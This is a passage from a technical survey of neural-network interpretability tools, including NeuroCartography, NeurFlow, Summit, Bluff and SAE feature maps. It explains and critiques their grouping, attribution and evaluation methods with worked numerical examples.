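Min-hashing puts all the images in a random order and records the place of the earliest one in each unit's set. Two units get the same place only if the earliest image in their combined set belongs to both. Every image in the combined set is equally likely to come first, so the probability of a match is the Jaccard similarity, s, which is the number of shared images divided by the number of images in the combined set.

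One matching number is weak evidence, so the system repeats the process with many random orders. It divides the resulting numbers into b bands of r numbers each. Two units collide, which means that they land in the same bucket, if all r numbers match in at least one band. A particular band matches with probability s^r and fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability of a collision is

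1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Collisions become rarer as r increases and more common as b increases. Locality-sensitive hashing, this second technique, saves time because the system only has to check which units share a bucket.

For the first stage, Park and colleagues chose r = 3 and b = 2,000, which is very lenient. Two units that share 50 of their 200 top images have a similarity of only 0.14 but collide more than 99% of the time. Units that share 26 images collide about half the time, and those that share ten collide about 3% of the time. This leniency makes sense because the second stage can divide a preliminary group but cannot reunite units that the first stage separated.

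Computing every unit's activation maps for every image took about five hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, and the system had to do it twice. Each of the other steps, including the hashing, took less than an hour.

### How tight the groups are

The second stage uses r = 15 and b = 20, which is much stricter on a single image. Units with an overlap of 0.8 collide about 51% of the time, and units with an overlap of 0.6 only about 1%. The system repeats the comparison on up to 100 images, drawn from the top images of the preliminary group, and groups two units if they collide on any of them. If P is the probability of a collision on one image and the images are independent, the probability of at least one collision in 100 images is 1 − (1 − P)^100.

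| Overlap of the two units | Chance of a collision on one image | Chance of at least one in 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.9% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Repeating the test on more images makes the groups looser. Two units need an overlap of about 0.80 to have an even chance of a collision on one image, but only about 0.59 over 100 images.

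The table probably overstates this effect for many pairs. The 100 images come from the top images of the whole preliminary group, so some activate only one of the two units and can't make them collide. If only 30 images activated both, units with an overlap of 0.6 would end up together about 25% of the time instead of 61%. Park and colleagues tried sample sizes between 50 and 200 images and saw little change in the groups. If the images were independent, the chance that units with an overlap of 0.6 end up together would rise from 38% to 85% over that range. Since the groups changed little, either few pairs have overlaps near 0.6 or the images are far from independent.

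Overlap also varies from image to image. Two units with an overlap of 0.9 on just one of 100 images have a 99% chance of being grouped, even if they don't overlap at all on the other 99 images. Being in the same group is therefore good evidence that two units fired in the same places at least once, but not that they usually do.

The cut-off at zero can loosen the groups further, because a barely positive value counts as much as a very high one. Suppose two unrelated units are each positive at 160 of the 196 positions in a mixed4c map. By chance, they would share about 131 positions, which gives an overlap of 0.69. Over 100 such images, they would almost certainly collide. A higher cut-off would reduce this risk by keeping only the positions where each unit responds strongly.

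Comparing positions can also separate units that a person would keep together. InceptionV1 has a family of units that detect curves, each tuned to a different orientation. Park and colleagues found that the first stage grouped these units and the second stage split them up, because curves at different angles activate different parts of the map. Someone studying curve detection might prefer the group from the first stage.

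### A separate map for things that occur together

Units that detect a dog's face and units that detect a dog's tail belong in different groups, but it is useful to know that faces and tails often appear together. Park and colleagues record such relationships in an embedding, which gives every unit a learned vector and places related units close together. The embedding covers all the layers, whereas each group contains units from only one layer.

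To find related units, the system takes each image and lists the units that have it among their top 200. It shuffles the list and pairs each unit with the next. Training then adjusts the vectors V to reduce the following quantity for each pair of units i and j:

−log σ(V_i · V_j) + Σ_m [−log(1 − σ(V_i · V_m)) − log(1 − σ(V_j · V_m))]

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term is small when the two vectors point in the same direction, so it pulls the pair together. The sum runs over ten units m chosen at random from the same layer and pushes both vectors away from the vectors of those units. Pairing only neighbours in the shuffled list limits the computation, and indirect relationships still emerge. For example, if training pulls a face unit towards a fur unit and the fur unit towards a tail unit, the face and tail units also end up close. UMAP then reduces the vectors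 to two dimensions.

On the resulting map, a few units lie far from all the others. Their example patches show watermarks, the faint lettering that picture agencies print across photographs. A watermark can appear on a picture of a car, a dog or a pineapple, so the units that detect watermarks often fire together but don't regularly fire with any particular object detector. The grouping method also put four of the watermark units in mixed5b into one group, which supports this explanation. The two results are not fully independent, since both start from the same lists of top images.

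### Opening a group in the interface

NeuroCartography displays the map of units beside a graph of groups. When a user selects a class, the graph shows the groups most important to that class, arranged by layer. The system scores each unit by counting the images of the class for which the unit is among the five most active in its layer, then scores each group by averaging the scores of up to ten of its highest-scoring units. It draws lines between groups using a method adapted from Summit, the earlier system for class-level attribution graphs. The lines reflect the number of images of the class for which a connection is a main route for high activations, so the graph does not show connections that suppress a unit, whereas CNNVis does.

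Pointing at a group opens a panel of example patches for its member units and highlights these units on the map. In an example for the class "Maltese dog", one member of a "dog face" group, unit 734 in mixed4e, lies some distance from the rest. Clicking on it shows its nearest neighbours, which include units for furry bodies and furry heads, so the user can see that it still belongs among the dog units. A person wrote all the labels.

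The graph can also trace a group's effects on later layers. When the user clicks on a group, the system sets every value in its units' activation maps to 1, without any input image, and passes the result through the later layers. Starting from a "dog face" group in mixed4c, this activates a "furry dog face" group in a later layer, and groups that matter for other breeds such as the beagle. No photograph would activate one group uniformly at every position and leave the rest of the layer inactive, so this mode shows which groups the weights connect, but not what happens when the network processes a photo of a dog.

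### Testing the groups on people

Park and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the groups. They recruited 244 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them sets of example patches, with six units in each set. Some sets contained five units from the same group and one "intruder" drawn at random from the rest of the network, and others contained six random units. The workers knew that a set might have three to five related units or none, and chose the units they thought belonged together.

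Of the 99 sets, NeuroCartography produced 43%, researchers picked 43% by hand, and 14% were random. The workers made 3,374 judgements and wrote a short label for each group they saw.

| Measure | NeuroCartography | Hand-picked groups | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders wrongly included | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% |
| Area under the curve | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of workers' labels | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

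The baseline in the first row comes from the random sets, where workers often saw a pattern that wasn't there. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen member attracts more votes than a randomly chosen intruder. This measure leaves out workers who saw no group in a set, which probably makes the groups look somewhat more coherent. For the last row, a language model measured how close the labels were in meaning, so that "dots" and "circles" would count as similar. The baseline for that row is the average similarity between labels for different sets.

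Most workers could therefore pick out a random unit placed in a NeuroCartography group, though not quite as easily as in a hand-picked group. But random intruders are easy to spot, like a unit that detects watermarks among units that detect dogs' faces. An intruder from a neighbouring group, such as a unit that detects bears' faces, might not stand out, so it would have tested whether the group boundaries are in the right place. That test matters more here because the method's main weakness is that its groups may be too loose. The workers also saw only each unit's strongest examples, so they could not tell whether two units behave differently on weaker ones.

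### NeurFlow: one unit in several groups

Polysemantic units do not fit neatly into one group. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot split such a unit among the groups that match its different responses.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) splits each unit's responses before grouping. For one class at a time, it cuts images that the network assigns to that class into about 2,500 overlapping patches, at full, half and quarter size. It describes each unit by the 50 patches that activate it most.

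The method then takes the class's output as its first target and looks in the layer below for the 16 units whose removal would most change the target's top 50 patches. There are too many possible sets of 16 to try them all, so it estimates each unit's importance with integrated gradients, a form of attribution. It scales the unit's output from near zero to its actual value in 50 steps, averages the rate at which the target's activation changes along the way, and multiplies this average by the unit's output. Averaging over the steps captures a unit's effect even if it has levelled off by the time the unit's output reaches its actual value. The method keeps the 16 units with the largest scores in absolute value, then repeats the search one layer down with each of them as the target.

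It groups the selected units in three steps:

1. It describes each of a unit's 50 patches by the average activations that the patch produces across a layer, then clusters the patches. It tries two clusters, then three, and so on, and keeps the number that separates them best. Each cluster stands for one meaning of the unit.
2. It averages the descriptions of the patches in each cluster, then clusters these averages across all the selected units.
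3. It puts two units in the same group if any of their meanings fall into the same cluster.

Suppose that, for the class "bee", unit 1 responds to petals and leaves, unit 2 to petals and wings, and unit 3 only to leaves. Units 1 and 2 would form a petal group, and units 1 and 3 would form a leaf group, so unit 1 would belong to both. The first step always splits a unit's patches into at least two clusters, so it would split unit 3's even though they all show leaves, perhaps into light and dark ones. The second step can correct this by putting both clusters in the leaf group.

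NeurFlow separates the meanings that a unit has within one class, so finding only one meaning there doesn't show that the unit has only one in the whole network. The unit for cats and cars, for example, would probably look like a simple cat unit in an analysis of a cat class, because few of the patches would contain a car.

### A graph of the groups

NeurFlow arranges the groups in a tree, with the class at the top and earlier layers below. It scales the importance scores between units so that their absolute values add up to 1 for each meaning of the target unit. The weight of a link between two groups is the sum of the scaled scores between their units. These scores can be negative, so contributions of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel out, and the tree can hide opposing influences. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping two averages for each edge. Larger groups in NeurFlow also tend to have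 larger link weights because there are more scores to add up.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, names each group from its patches and describes how groups in one layer might combine to form those in the next. The prompt includes a note that some images are outliers and that the model may ignore any that don't fit the common theme. This makes the names tidier, but the patches most likely to contradict a name may have no effect on it.

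### What the NeurFlow tests measure

Cao and colleagues mostly tested the selection of units, using InceptionV1 and ResNet50. In one test, they measured what share of a target unit's top 50 patches survived the removal of the selected units. They used 50 targets and selections of 10, 30 and 50 units, and compared each selection with 100 random sets of the same size. The selected units did better on average in every layer tested, and the few random sets that beat them did so by a negligible margin.

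They also switched off the selected units and measured the network's accuracy on 50 classes. In layer 5a of InceptionV1, accuracy fell almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random units had little effect. Keeping only the selected units preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. Selecting 50% more units made almost no difference in ResNet50 but improved accuracy by 25% in one layer of InceptionV1, so 16 units per target were not always enough.

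Random sets are a weak baseline, since most units in a layer have little to do with any particular class. The differences were much smaller when NeurFlow was compared with an older method that picks the units with the largest connection weights. NeurFlow's selections left a smaller share of the top patches intact than the older method's, by 0.082 in ResNet50 (about four of the 50 patches per unit) and 0.013 in InceptionV1 (less than one patch).

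The importance scores also predicted the effect of removing units. For single units, the correlation between score and effect was above 0.6 in every layer and close to perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It weakened as Cao and colleagues removed more units at once. These results support the links between individual units more strongly than those between large groups.

These experiments show that the selected units matter, but they would have given the same results if the method had grouped those units at random. The best evidence about the groups themselves is a case study of the class "bee" in ResNet50. An earlier study had used captions to argue that the network associated bees with flower petals. In one late layer, Cao and colleagues found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most images that the network wrongly labelled "bee" strongly activated both the petal and green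 groups.

Switching off either group changed the prediction from "bee" to something else, while switching off random units hardly affected it. Cao and colleagues then looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most when they switched off each group. For the petal group, these images contained petals, and for the green group, they had green backgrounds. This check links each group to real images through its effect on the output, not only through the patches that defined it. They repeated this for bald eagles and great white sharks with similar results. However, they judged the match between images and groups by eye, and they did not test whether every unit in a group is needed in any of the three cases.

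## Graphs of the units that recur across a class: Summit

NeuroCartography adapted its method for drawing connections from Summit, an earlier system that works with single units instead of groups. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) wanted to show how a network represents an entire class, such as "tench". Most methods then explained one image at a time, and comparing explanations for hundreds of images is tedious. An activation atlas covers many images, but it doesn't show how the units in one layer feed those in the next.

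In Summit's class-level attribution graphs, the nodes are units of InceptionV1 that respond strongly to many images of the class, and the links are connections that carry large contributions for many of those images. The prompt-level graphs of language models are also called attribution graphs, but each covers a single prompt. A tool described in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* can produce these prompt-level graphs in seconds.

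### Counting the strongest units

Summit runs ImageNet's 1.2 million training images through the network and reduces each unit's activation map to its highest value. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum because the mean would understate a strong response to one small object.

For each image, Summit then converts the maxima in each layer to shares of the layer's total and records the strongest units, starting with the largest, up to a combined share of 3%. Recording a fixed number, such as five, would add four irrelevant units whenever a single unit dominated the layer, and would leave some out whenever ten responded about equally. Hohman and colleagues call the recorded units the "top" 3% of channels, but the percentage refers to their combined share of the total. The 15 strongest units in mixed4c are about 3% of its 512 units, but would usually hold much more than 3% of the total, because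 a few units have far higher values than the rest.

The system then counts how many images of the class each unit was recorded for. If a unit in the "tench" graph has a count of 900, it was among the strongest in its layer for 900 tench photographs.

The paper's text and formula give different stopping rules. In the text, the method records units until their total exceeds the threshold, so the unit that crosses the threshold is included. The formula excludes that unit because it takes the largest number of units whose total is no greater than the threshold. The following example uses three images and a layer of four units, with a threshold of 50% because the layer is so small.

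| Image | Fingers | Scales | Water | Grass | Recorded under the wording | Recorded under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) | 4 (20%) | 2 (10%) | fingers, scales | fingers |
| 2 | 4 (20%) | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) | scales | none |
| 3 | 9 (45%) | 5 (25%) | 3 (15%) | 3 (15%) | fingers, scales | fingers |

The scales unit has a count of 3 under the wording but 0 under the formula, while the fingers unit has a count of 2 under both. Scales therefore looks more important than fingers only under the wording.

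The two rules differ by exactly one unit per layer and image. This can matter because 3% of the weight may cover only a few units. In mixed3a, which has 256 units, a single unit whose maximum is about eight times the layer's average exceeds the threshold, and the formula would record nothing for that image. The wording therefore seems more likely to match what the researchers did. According to the description of the published code, *summit notebooks*, the file activation-matrices.ipynb computes these counts, so anyone reproducing them exactly would need to check the rule there.

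### Counting the connections

A convolutional layer computes each unit's activation map by adding up contributions from the units of the layer before:

Y_j = Σ_i X_i * K_i^(j)

X_i is the activation map of earlier unit i, and K_i^(j) is a small grid of weights that links it to later unit j. The symbol * stands for convolution, which slides the grid over the map and, at each position, multiplies each weight by the activation beneath it and adds the products. Each term in the sum is therefore a map of one earlier unit's contribution.

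Summit measures the influence of unit i on unit j as the highest value in this contribution map. Suppose unit A has a peak activation of 6 and connects to a later unit through a single weight of 0.5, while unit B has a peak of 4 and a weight of 0.9. Their influences are 3 and 3.6, so B has more influence despite its lower activation.

For each image, Summit records the five earlier units that most influence each later unit. It then counts how many images of the class each connection was recorded for. Hohman and colleagues use a fixed number of connections per later unit because influence was less concentrated in a few units than activation was.

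Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a small intermediate layer, so a route between two main layers can have two steps. Summit gives the route the smaller of the two steps' image counts. If one step was recorded for 700 of a class's 1,300 images and the other for 600, the route gets a count of 600, even if no image had both steps recorded.

The program that counts the connections, *influence.py*, computes contributions only at every third position in each direction, which is 25 of the 196 positions in mixed4c. Where a single weight links two units, the program ignores the activations at the other 171 positions and can miss a strong response in a small area. It also records the five strongest inputs to every unit on every image, even if the unit's own output is zero. A connection with a count of 600 was therefore among the five strongest inputs in 600 images, but the later unit may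 not have fired in all of them.

### Choosing which units to draw

The resulting graph has 5,484 units and a few hundred thousand connections. (The program lists 508 units for mixed4a, instead of the 512 in the original design.) Summit reduces the graph to a readable size with Personalized PageRank, a version of an algorithm designed to rank web pages.

The algorithm can be pictured as a walker moving around the graph. At each step, the walker usually follows a connection, choosing those with high counts more often. Occasionally it jumps to any unit in the graph, choosing those with high counts more often. A unit's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

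r(v) = 0.15 p(v) + 0.85 Σ_u r(u) w(u,v) / W(u)

Here p(v) is the probability of jumping to unit v, w(u,v) is the count for the connection from u to v, and W(u) is the total count for all connections leaving u. The value 0.85 is the default in NetworkX, the software library that Summit uses.

Before calculating p, Summit divides each unit's count by the highest count in its layer. Hohman and colleagues do this because layers differ in how many connections they can have. The first and last layers in the graph each have only one neighbouring layer, so their scores would otherwise tend to be too low.

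Summit runs the algorithm for 100 iterations, which takes about 30 seconds per class. In each layer, it keeps the highest-scoring units, up to a combined 7.5% of the layer's total score. A unit can therefore be kept because of its connections even if it was rarely among the strongest in its layer.

The computation for all 1,000 classes took under 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors. A single class takes a few minutes on one processor. Connections take longer to process than units because the program computes a separate contribution map for every connected pair.

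### From a class to ten image patches

Summit's interface has three linked views. The Embedding View is a UMAP projection of each class's unit counts in one layer, with one dot per class. Classes that activate similar units appear close together. A small diagram of the network lets the user switch layers and watch the dots move. Each layer's layout starts from the previous one, which makes the movement easier to follow than if the layouts were computed separately.

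The Class Sidebar lists all classes, starting with those most similar to the selected one. For each class, it shows the network's accuracy and a histogram of the probabilities that the network gave to the class's images. A user can also sort the list by accuracy to find classes the network performs badly on.

Selecting a class in either view opens its graph in the third, the Attribution Graph View. Each layer is a row of synthetic icons, with mixed3a at the bottom and mixed5b at the top. Units with higher counts have larger icons, and connections with higher counts have thicker lines. A slider hides the less important units. Pointing at a unit highlights its connections and shows ten real image patches that strongly activate it. Moving the pointer across the icon also shows four other synthetic images, which can show different patterns that activate the same unit.

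The ten patches are the unit's strongest examples from the entire dataset, rather than from the images that produced the count. Hohman and colleagues took them from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. If a unit has a count of 900 for "tench", the user can't open those 900 photographs, and the ten patches might not include a tench. The patches help the user guess what the unit detects, but they don't show what it detected in images of the class.

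Users also can't trace a connection back to the images Summit counted for it. Highlighting a line shows the two units it connects, but not the images, because Summit adds each image to a running total for its class and saves only the total.

### Hands, quills and brown fur

The best-known result comes from the graph for the tench, a freshwater fish. In its lower layers, Hohman and colleagues found many units that they identified as detectors of fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. The first units for fish and scales appeared in layer mixed4d, and these responded to the body of the fish instead of its eyes, face or fins. The example patches showed fingers holding fish. The researchers looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person with a catch. Bäuerle and colleagues found the same by grouping whole images.

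The labels for the earliest units need caution, because early layers respond mainly to textures and simple patterns. A unit that responds to smooth, skin-coloured surfaces could look like a finger detector in ten well-chosen patches. The graph still helped the researchers find something that anyone can confirm in the photographs. Their further conclusion, that the network uses its people detectors to represent the class, needs different evidence, because units that detect people would respond to these photographs whether or not those units affected the score for "tench".

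For comparison, Hohman and colleagues looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no people detectors. It had few units for parts of a fish but many for textures such as stripes and quills, and these fed a unit for orange fish in one of the last layers. The comparison shows that the graph reflects what is in the photographs, but not whether the network relies on the people in tench photographs. If lionfish photographs contain no people, a graph of strong activations should lack people detectors either way.

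The researchers also compared the graphs of "black bear" and "brown bear". In mixed4c, the two graphs shared many units, some of which responded to bears in general. Closer to the output, they had separate units for black or brown fur and for the faces of each kind of bear. Hohman and colleagues infer that the network tells the bears apart by colour, as a person might. This is plausible, but black and brown bears also differ in face and build, so recolouring the fur in some photographs would test it more directly.

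A class's neighbours can change between layers. "Horsecart" was close to machines such as harvesters, threshers and snowploughs in the early layers, moved towards bison, wild boar and oxen in the middle layers, and returned to the machines in the final layer. Its graph contained units for people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and horses with saddles and other gear. The movement of a dot might be an effect of the UMAP projection, but the researchers also looked at which classes were nearest in each layer.

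The number of units in a row can also suggest how concentrated a class's representation is. In mixed5a, "strawberry" has a few large icons, while "drum" has many smaller ones. Hohman and colleagues suggest that the network already has specific strawberry detectors at that stage but has to combine several detectors to recognise a drum. The same pattern could also arise if different drum photographs activate different units, perhaps because some drums appear on stage and others in a shop. Many units may then have low counts even if each photograph activates only a few.

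### Five units that fired on everything

Some units appeared as important in classes that had nothing in common. Hohman and colleagues inspected the graphs and found five such units: 67 and 190 in mixed3a, and 390, 399 and 412 in mixed3b. Unit 67, for instance, responded to the frame of the image. They checked by hand that the five units fired regardless of content in more than 100 classes, then checked all classes by computer. They excluded the units and recomputed the counts and all the graphs.

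These units exposed a weakness in Summit's counting method, which compares a unit with the other units in its layer but not with its own usual values, so a unit whose values are always high will get a high count for every class. Neural Activation Patterns, described earlier, reduces this problem by dividing each unit's values by its largest value. Another solution would be to compare a unit's count for one class with its average count across all classes. If a unit was recorded for 90% of tench photographs and 88% of all photographs, its high count for tench would be little evidence that it responds specifically to tench.

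Excluding five units by name removes the worst cases but doesn't change the method, so a unit that fires strongly on most outdoor photographs could still appear in the graphs of hundreds of classes. Hohman and colleagues note that Summit has no automatic way to measure whether a unit detects something meaningful.

It is also unclear whether the five units affect the network's predictions. Later layers could use information about the edge of the image to interpret nearby activations. The researchers showed that strong firing in these units doesn't distinguish classes, but they didn't switch the units off to see whether the predictions changed.

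The published program also doesn't seem to carry out the exclusion as the paper describes it. When *influence.py* computes the inputs to a layer, it applies the numbers of that layer's excluded units to the previous layer. For mixed3b, it excludes inputs numbered 390, 399 and 412, which has no effect because mixed3a has only 256 units. Units 67 and 190 of mixed3a can therefore still rank among the five strongest inputs. The researchers may have run a different version. A later step may also remove these units from the finished graph, but that would not restore the inputs they displaced.

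### Paths that no image took

Because Summit adds up each connection separately, a graph can contain a path that no image used. Suppose a class has 100 photographs, half showing a tench in an angler's hands and half showing one under water. The strongest units and connections form these paths:

| Photographs | Early unit | Middle unit | Late unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in hands | fingers | fish body | caught fish |
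| 50 under water | weeds | fish body | swimming fish |

Each of the four connections has a count of 50. The finished graph therefore shows a route from fingers, through the unit for a fish's body, to the unit for a swimming fish, even though no photograph follows that route. The counts would be the same if 25 photographs had followed each of the four possible routes, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart.

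Saving the image numbers for each connection would solve this problem. A user could then select two connections and see which photographs they share. In this example, the connection from fingers to fish body and the one from fish body to swimming fish would share none. Five inputs for each of 5,484 units would produce about 36 million records for a class of 1,300 images, not counting the intermediate layers. That is a lot to send to a web browser, but a server could easily store the records and return only the photographs a user requests.

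The pool also includes photographs that the network classified incorrectly, because the program groups images by their ImageNet labels. If the network classifies a photograph of a tench as another fish, the photograph still contributes to the "tench" graph. Separate graphs for correct and incorrect predictions could show where the graphs begin to differ.

### Suppression and the class score

Taking maxima also hides connections that suppress a unit. Suppose an earlier unit has a peak activation of 10 and connects to a later unit through a weight of −0.9. It contributes −9 at its peak and 0 wherever it doesn't fire. Summit takes the maximum, 0, and would rank this unit below one that contributes 0.1, yet the −9 might be why the later unit stayed inactive.

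This could matter most for similar classes. If a unit for brown fur suppressed a later unit for black bears, it would help the network tell the two species apart, but the graph wouldn't show the connection. CNNVis does show such connections, although its edges represent the network's fixed weights rather than their effect on particular images.

Despite the graph's name, Summit never calculates a unit's contribution to the class score. It uses the class label only to choose which photographs to count. Units in these layers never have negative outputs, but they can still lower the score. Suppose a water unit has an activation of 10, and each increase of 1 in its activation lowers the "tench" score by 0.2. A scale unit has an activation of 2, and each increase of 1 raises the score by 1.5. By the gradient method used for activation atlases, water contributes −2 and scales contribute 3. Summit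 would rank water higher because it uses only the activations.

*Influence-Directed Explanations* (2018) instead ranks units by their influence on a choice between classes. In most of the images shown, the unit in one layer that most influenced the network's preference for "sports car" over "convertible" highlighted the top of the car, which is where a person would look to decide. A count of strong activations might favour units for wheels or roads, which are common in photographs of both classes.

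Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how best to measure attribution. They suggest replacing the activations with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction backwards through the network. They argue that any better measure would improve Summit, because researchers would still have to combine its results across positions and images. This is a reasonable defence of the interface and of aggregation in general, but it doesn't support the findings about tench and bears, because the published graphs use activations.

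The Summit paper also discusses the settings, which include the 3% threshold, the five inputs per unit and the 7.5% threshold for the finished graph. It reports few differences in tests as the number of images grew large. It doesn't report how much the graphs changed, and more images can't remove every effect of a setting. In the example with two rules for the threshold, repeating the same three images a thousand times would give scales a count of 3,000 under one rule and still 0 under the other.

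The evidence that Summit helps people consists of cases its developers explored themselves. They presented it to researchers in industry and government laboratories and discussed long-term studies, but they didn't run a controlled user study. The cases show that the graphs can prompt good questions about a dataset, but not how often other users would find real problems or how often the graphs would suggest problems that don't exist.

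### Comparing normal and attacked images

*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) adapted Summit's graphs to study adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. It compares ordinary images of the original class, ordinary images of the class the attacker wants, and altered images from successful attacks. For example, it can compare images of pandas, images of armadillos, and altered images of pandas that InceptionV1 classifies as armadillos.

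Bluff measures a unit's importance by the median of its maxima over a set of images, and measures a connection's influence in the same way. Das and colleagues chose medians because the sets differ in size, and raw counts would favour the largest set. Medians also reduce the effect of extreme values, but they can hide a subtype. If a unit has a maximum of 0 in 60 images and 10 in the other 40, its median is 0, though Summit's count could still include the 40 images in which it fired.

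In each layer, Bluff keeps the ten most important units for the original class, the ten most important for the target class, and the five most important for each attack strength (the limit on how much the attacker may change an image). It colours units green if they matter only to the original class, blue if they matter only to the target, orange if they matter to both, and red if they appear only under attack. It finds the units that an attack excites or inhibits by subtracting each unit's median response to ordinary images from its median response to attacked ones. A unit that fires on every image therefore gets a value near zero, unless the attack changes its response.

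In the panda example, the attack excited units that seemed to detect brown birds, scales, bumps and mesh. Das and colleagues suggest that a small, round, brown body looks more like an armadillo than a panda. Another attack made the network mistake diamondback snakes for vine snakes. It activated units for blue things, including blue birds, although vine snakes are green. The developers chose these cases as usage scenarios and didn't block the units to see whether the attacks would fail.

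Das and colleagues write that ordinary images of either class do not activate the red units, but the method shows only that these units missed the top ten. A unit in eleventh place could appear in red even if it responds strongly to ordinary pandas.

Bluff can also compare attacks of different strengths. For the snakes, the weaker attack relied more than the stronger one on units that are not typical of either class. However, each set contains only successful attacks. The two attacks may have succeeded on different photographs, so some of the difference might come from the photographs rather than the attack's strength.

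### Concepts and circuits in place of units

Later systems changed what the nodes represent. In the *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), each node is a visual concept that the method finds in one layer for a chosen class, without a predefined list. Lines between layers show how much each concept contributes to later ones, and darker lines mean larger contributions. The name comes from neuroscience, where a connectome describes all of a brain's elements and connections. Using concepts as nodes avoids Summit's assumption that each unit stands for one thing, and NeurFlow's overlapping groups also avoid it.

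*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) divides the graph itself into several circuits for a given query, each intended to represent one concept. It connects two units only if one depends on the other and their meanings match. Separate circuits could keep apart the fingers and the swimming fish from the earlier example, which Summit would merge. But requiring related meanings could exclude a real connection that makes no sense to a person, such as the one between blue birds and vine snakes.

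*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026) is a more recent tool for viewing individual units and studying how well the units in different layers separate classes. The user starts with an overview of the dataset and can drill down to individual examples.

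## Maps and trees of features in language models

The units of a language model are poorly suited to grouping because they tend to be polysemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents far more concepts than it has units, so several concepts have to share each unit. NeurFlow deals with a similar problem by sorting a unit's responses into separate meanings. Recent tools for language models group SAE features instead, because the autoencoder is meant to have separated the meanings already.

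The bottom level of the hierarchy contains features instead of the network's own units. These features belong to an autoencoder that someone trained after the network, and its developers chose how many features it would have. Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, includes some with about 16,000 features and others with about 65,000 for the same model, Gemma-2-2b. Training an autoencoder again can also produce different features.

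For language models, the dataset examples are snippets of text, usually with the most active token (a word or part of a word) highlighted. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool for models that sort texts into classes, such as news articles into four topics. SAEfarer does not group features. A user ranks them individually, for example by how often the model mistakes science articles for business articles when the feature is active, then opens one to see its snippets. When five doctoral students tried the tool, Kerrigan and colleagues found that the reason for an activation may lie outside the snippet.

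The students often asked to see the whole text. Copying a snippet into SAEfarer's test box can give different activations from the original, because the surrounding words that influenced the original activations are missing. Three of the students also wanted to find features that activate together, which the tool couldn't show.

### Three kinds of similarity

A tool can compare features by whether they activate together, by their directions, or by their descriptions. A description is a short phrase, usually written by a language model that has read some of the text that activates the feature.

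Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the first two comparisons precisely. Similarity of direction is the cosine of the angle between the directions that two features add to the reconstruction. Similarity of activation is

ρ(j, k) = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

where h_j is the activation of feature j on a token and E is the average over all tokens. It is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always in proportion. To compare descriptions, a tool typically uses an embedding model, which turns each phrase into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.

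Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two features' directions does not determine how often they fire together. Two features can have the same direction and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together, even if the autoencoder reconstructs every activation vector perfectly.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports two features in Gemma-2-2b that show how this can happen. One fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". The example below is a simplified version with a third feature and invented numbers.

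| Feature | Description | Direction | lion | Lion | lamp | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | starts with lower-case "l" | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | starts with capital "L" | (0.96, −0.28, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C | common nouns in lower case | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Features A and B have similar descriptions, and the cosine between their directions is 0.84, but they never fire on the same token, so their activation similarity is 0. A and C have unrelated descriptions and a cosine of 0, but their activations are proportional, so their activation similarity is 1. A map based on directions or descriptions would put A next to B, while a map based on activations would put A next to C. The first map is useful for seeing what kinds of things the model represents, and the second for seeing which things it represents at the same time.

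Convenience may also influence which measure a tool uses. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that a program can calculate the cosine from the autoencoder's weights, without running text through the model. For the same reason, the cosine doesn't show whether two features are active on the same tokens. Comparing descriptions lets users search for a concept in their own words.

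Suvorikova and colleagues also compare features by their effects on the model's output. If the later layers acted as a fixed linear function, the similarity between two features' effects would equal ρ multiplied by the cosine between their directions after those layers had transformed them. By this measure, A and B would have a similarity of 0, even if each had the same effect on the output when it fired.

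### Grouping descriptions in ConceptViz

ConceptViz, a tool by Li and colleagues, groups features by their descriptions. The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing features, and GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the text samples that most strongly activated each feature. An embedding model turns each description into 3,072 numbers, and UMAP uses these to lay out the 16,384 features of one layer.

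Ward clustering forms the groups. It starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. Li and colleagues use the results at 90, 30 and 10 groups as three levels of zoom. Groups average about 180 features at the finest level and about 1,640 at the coarsest.

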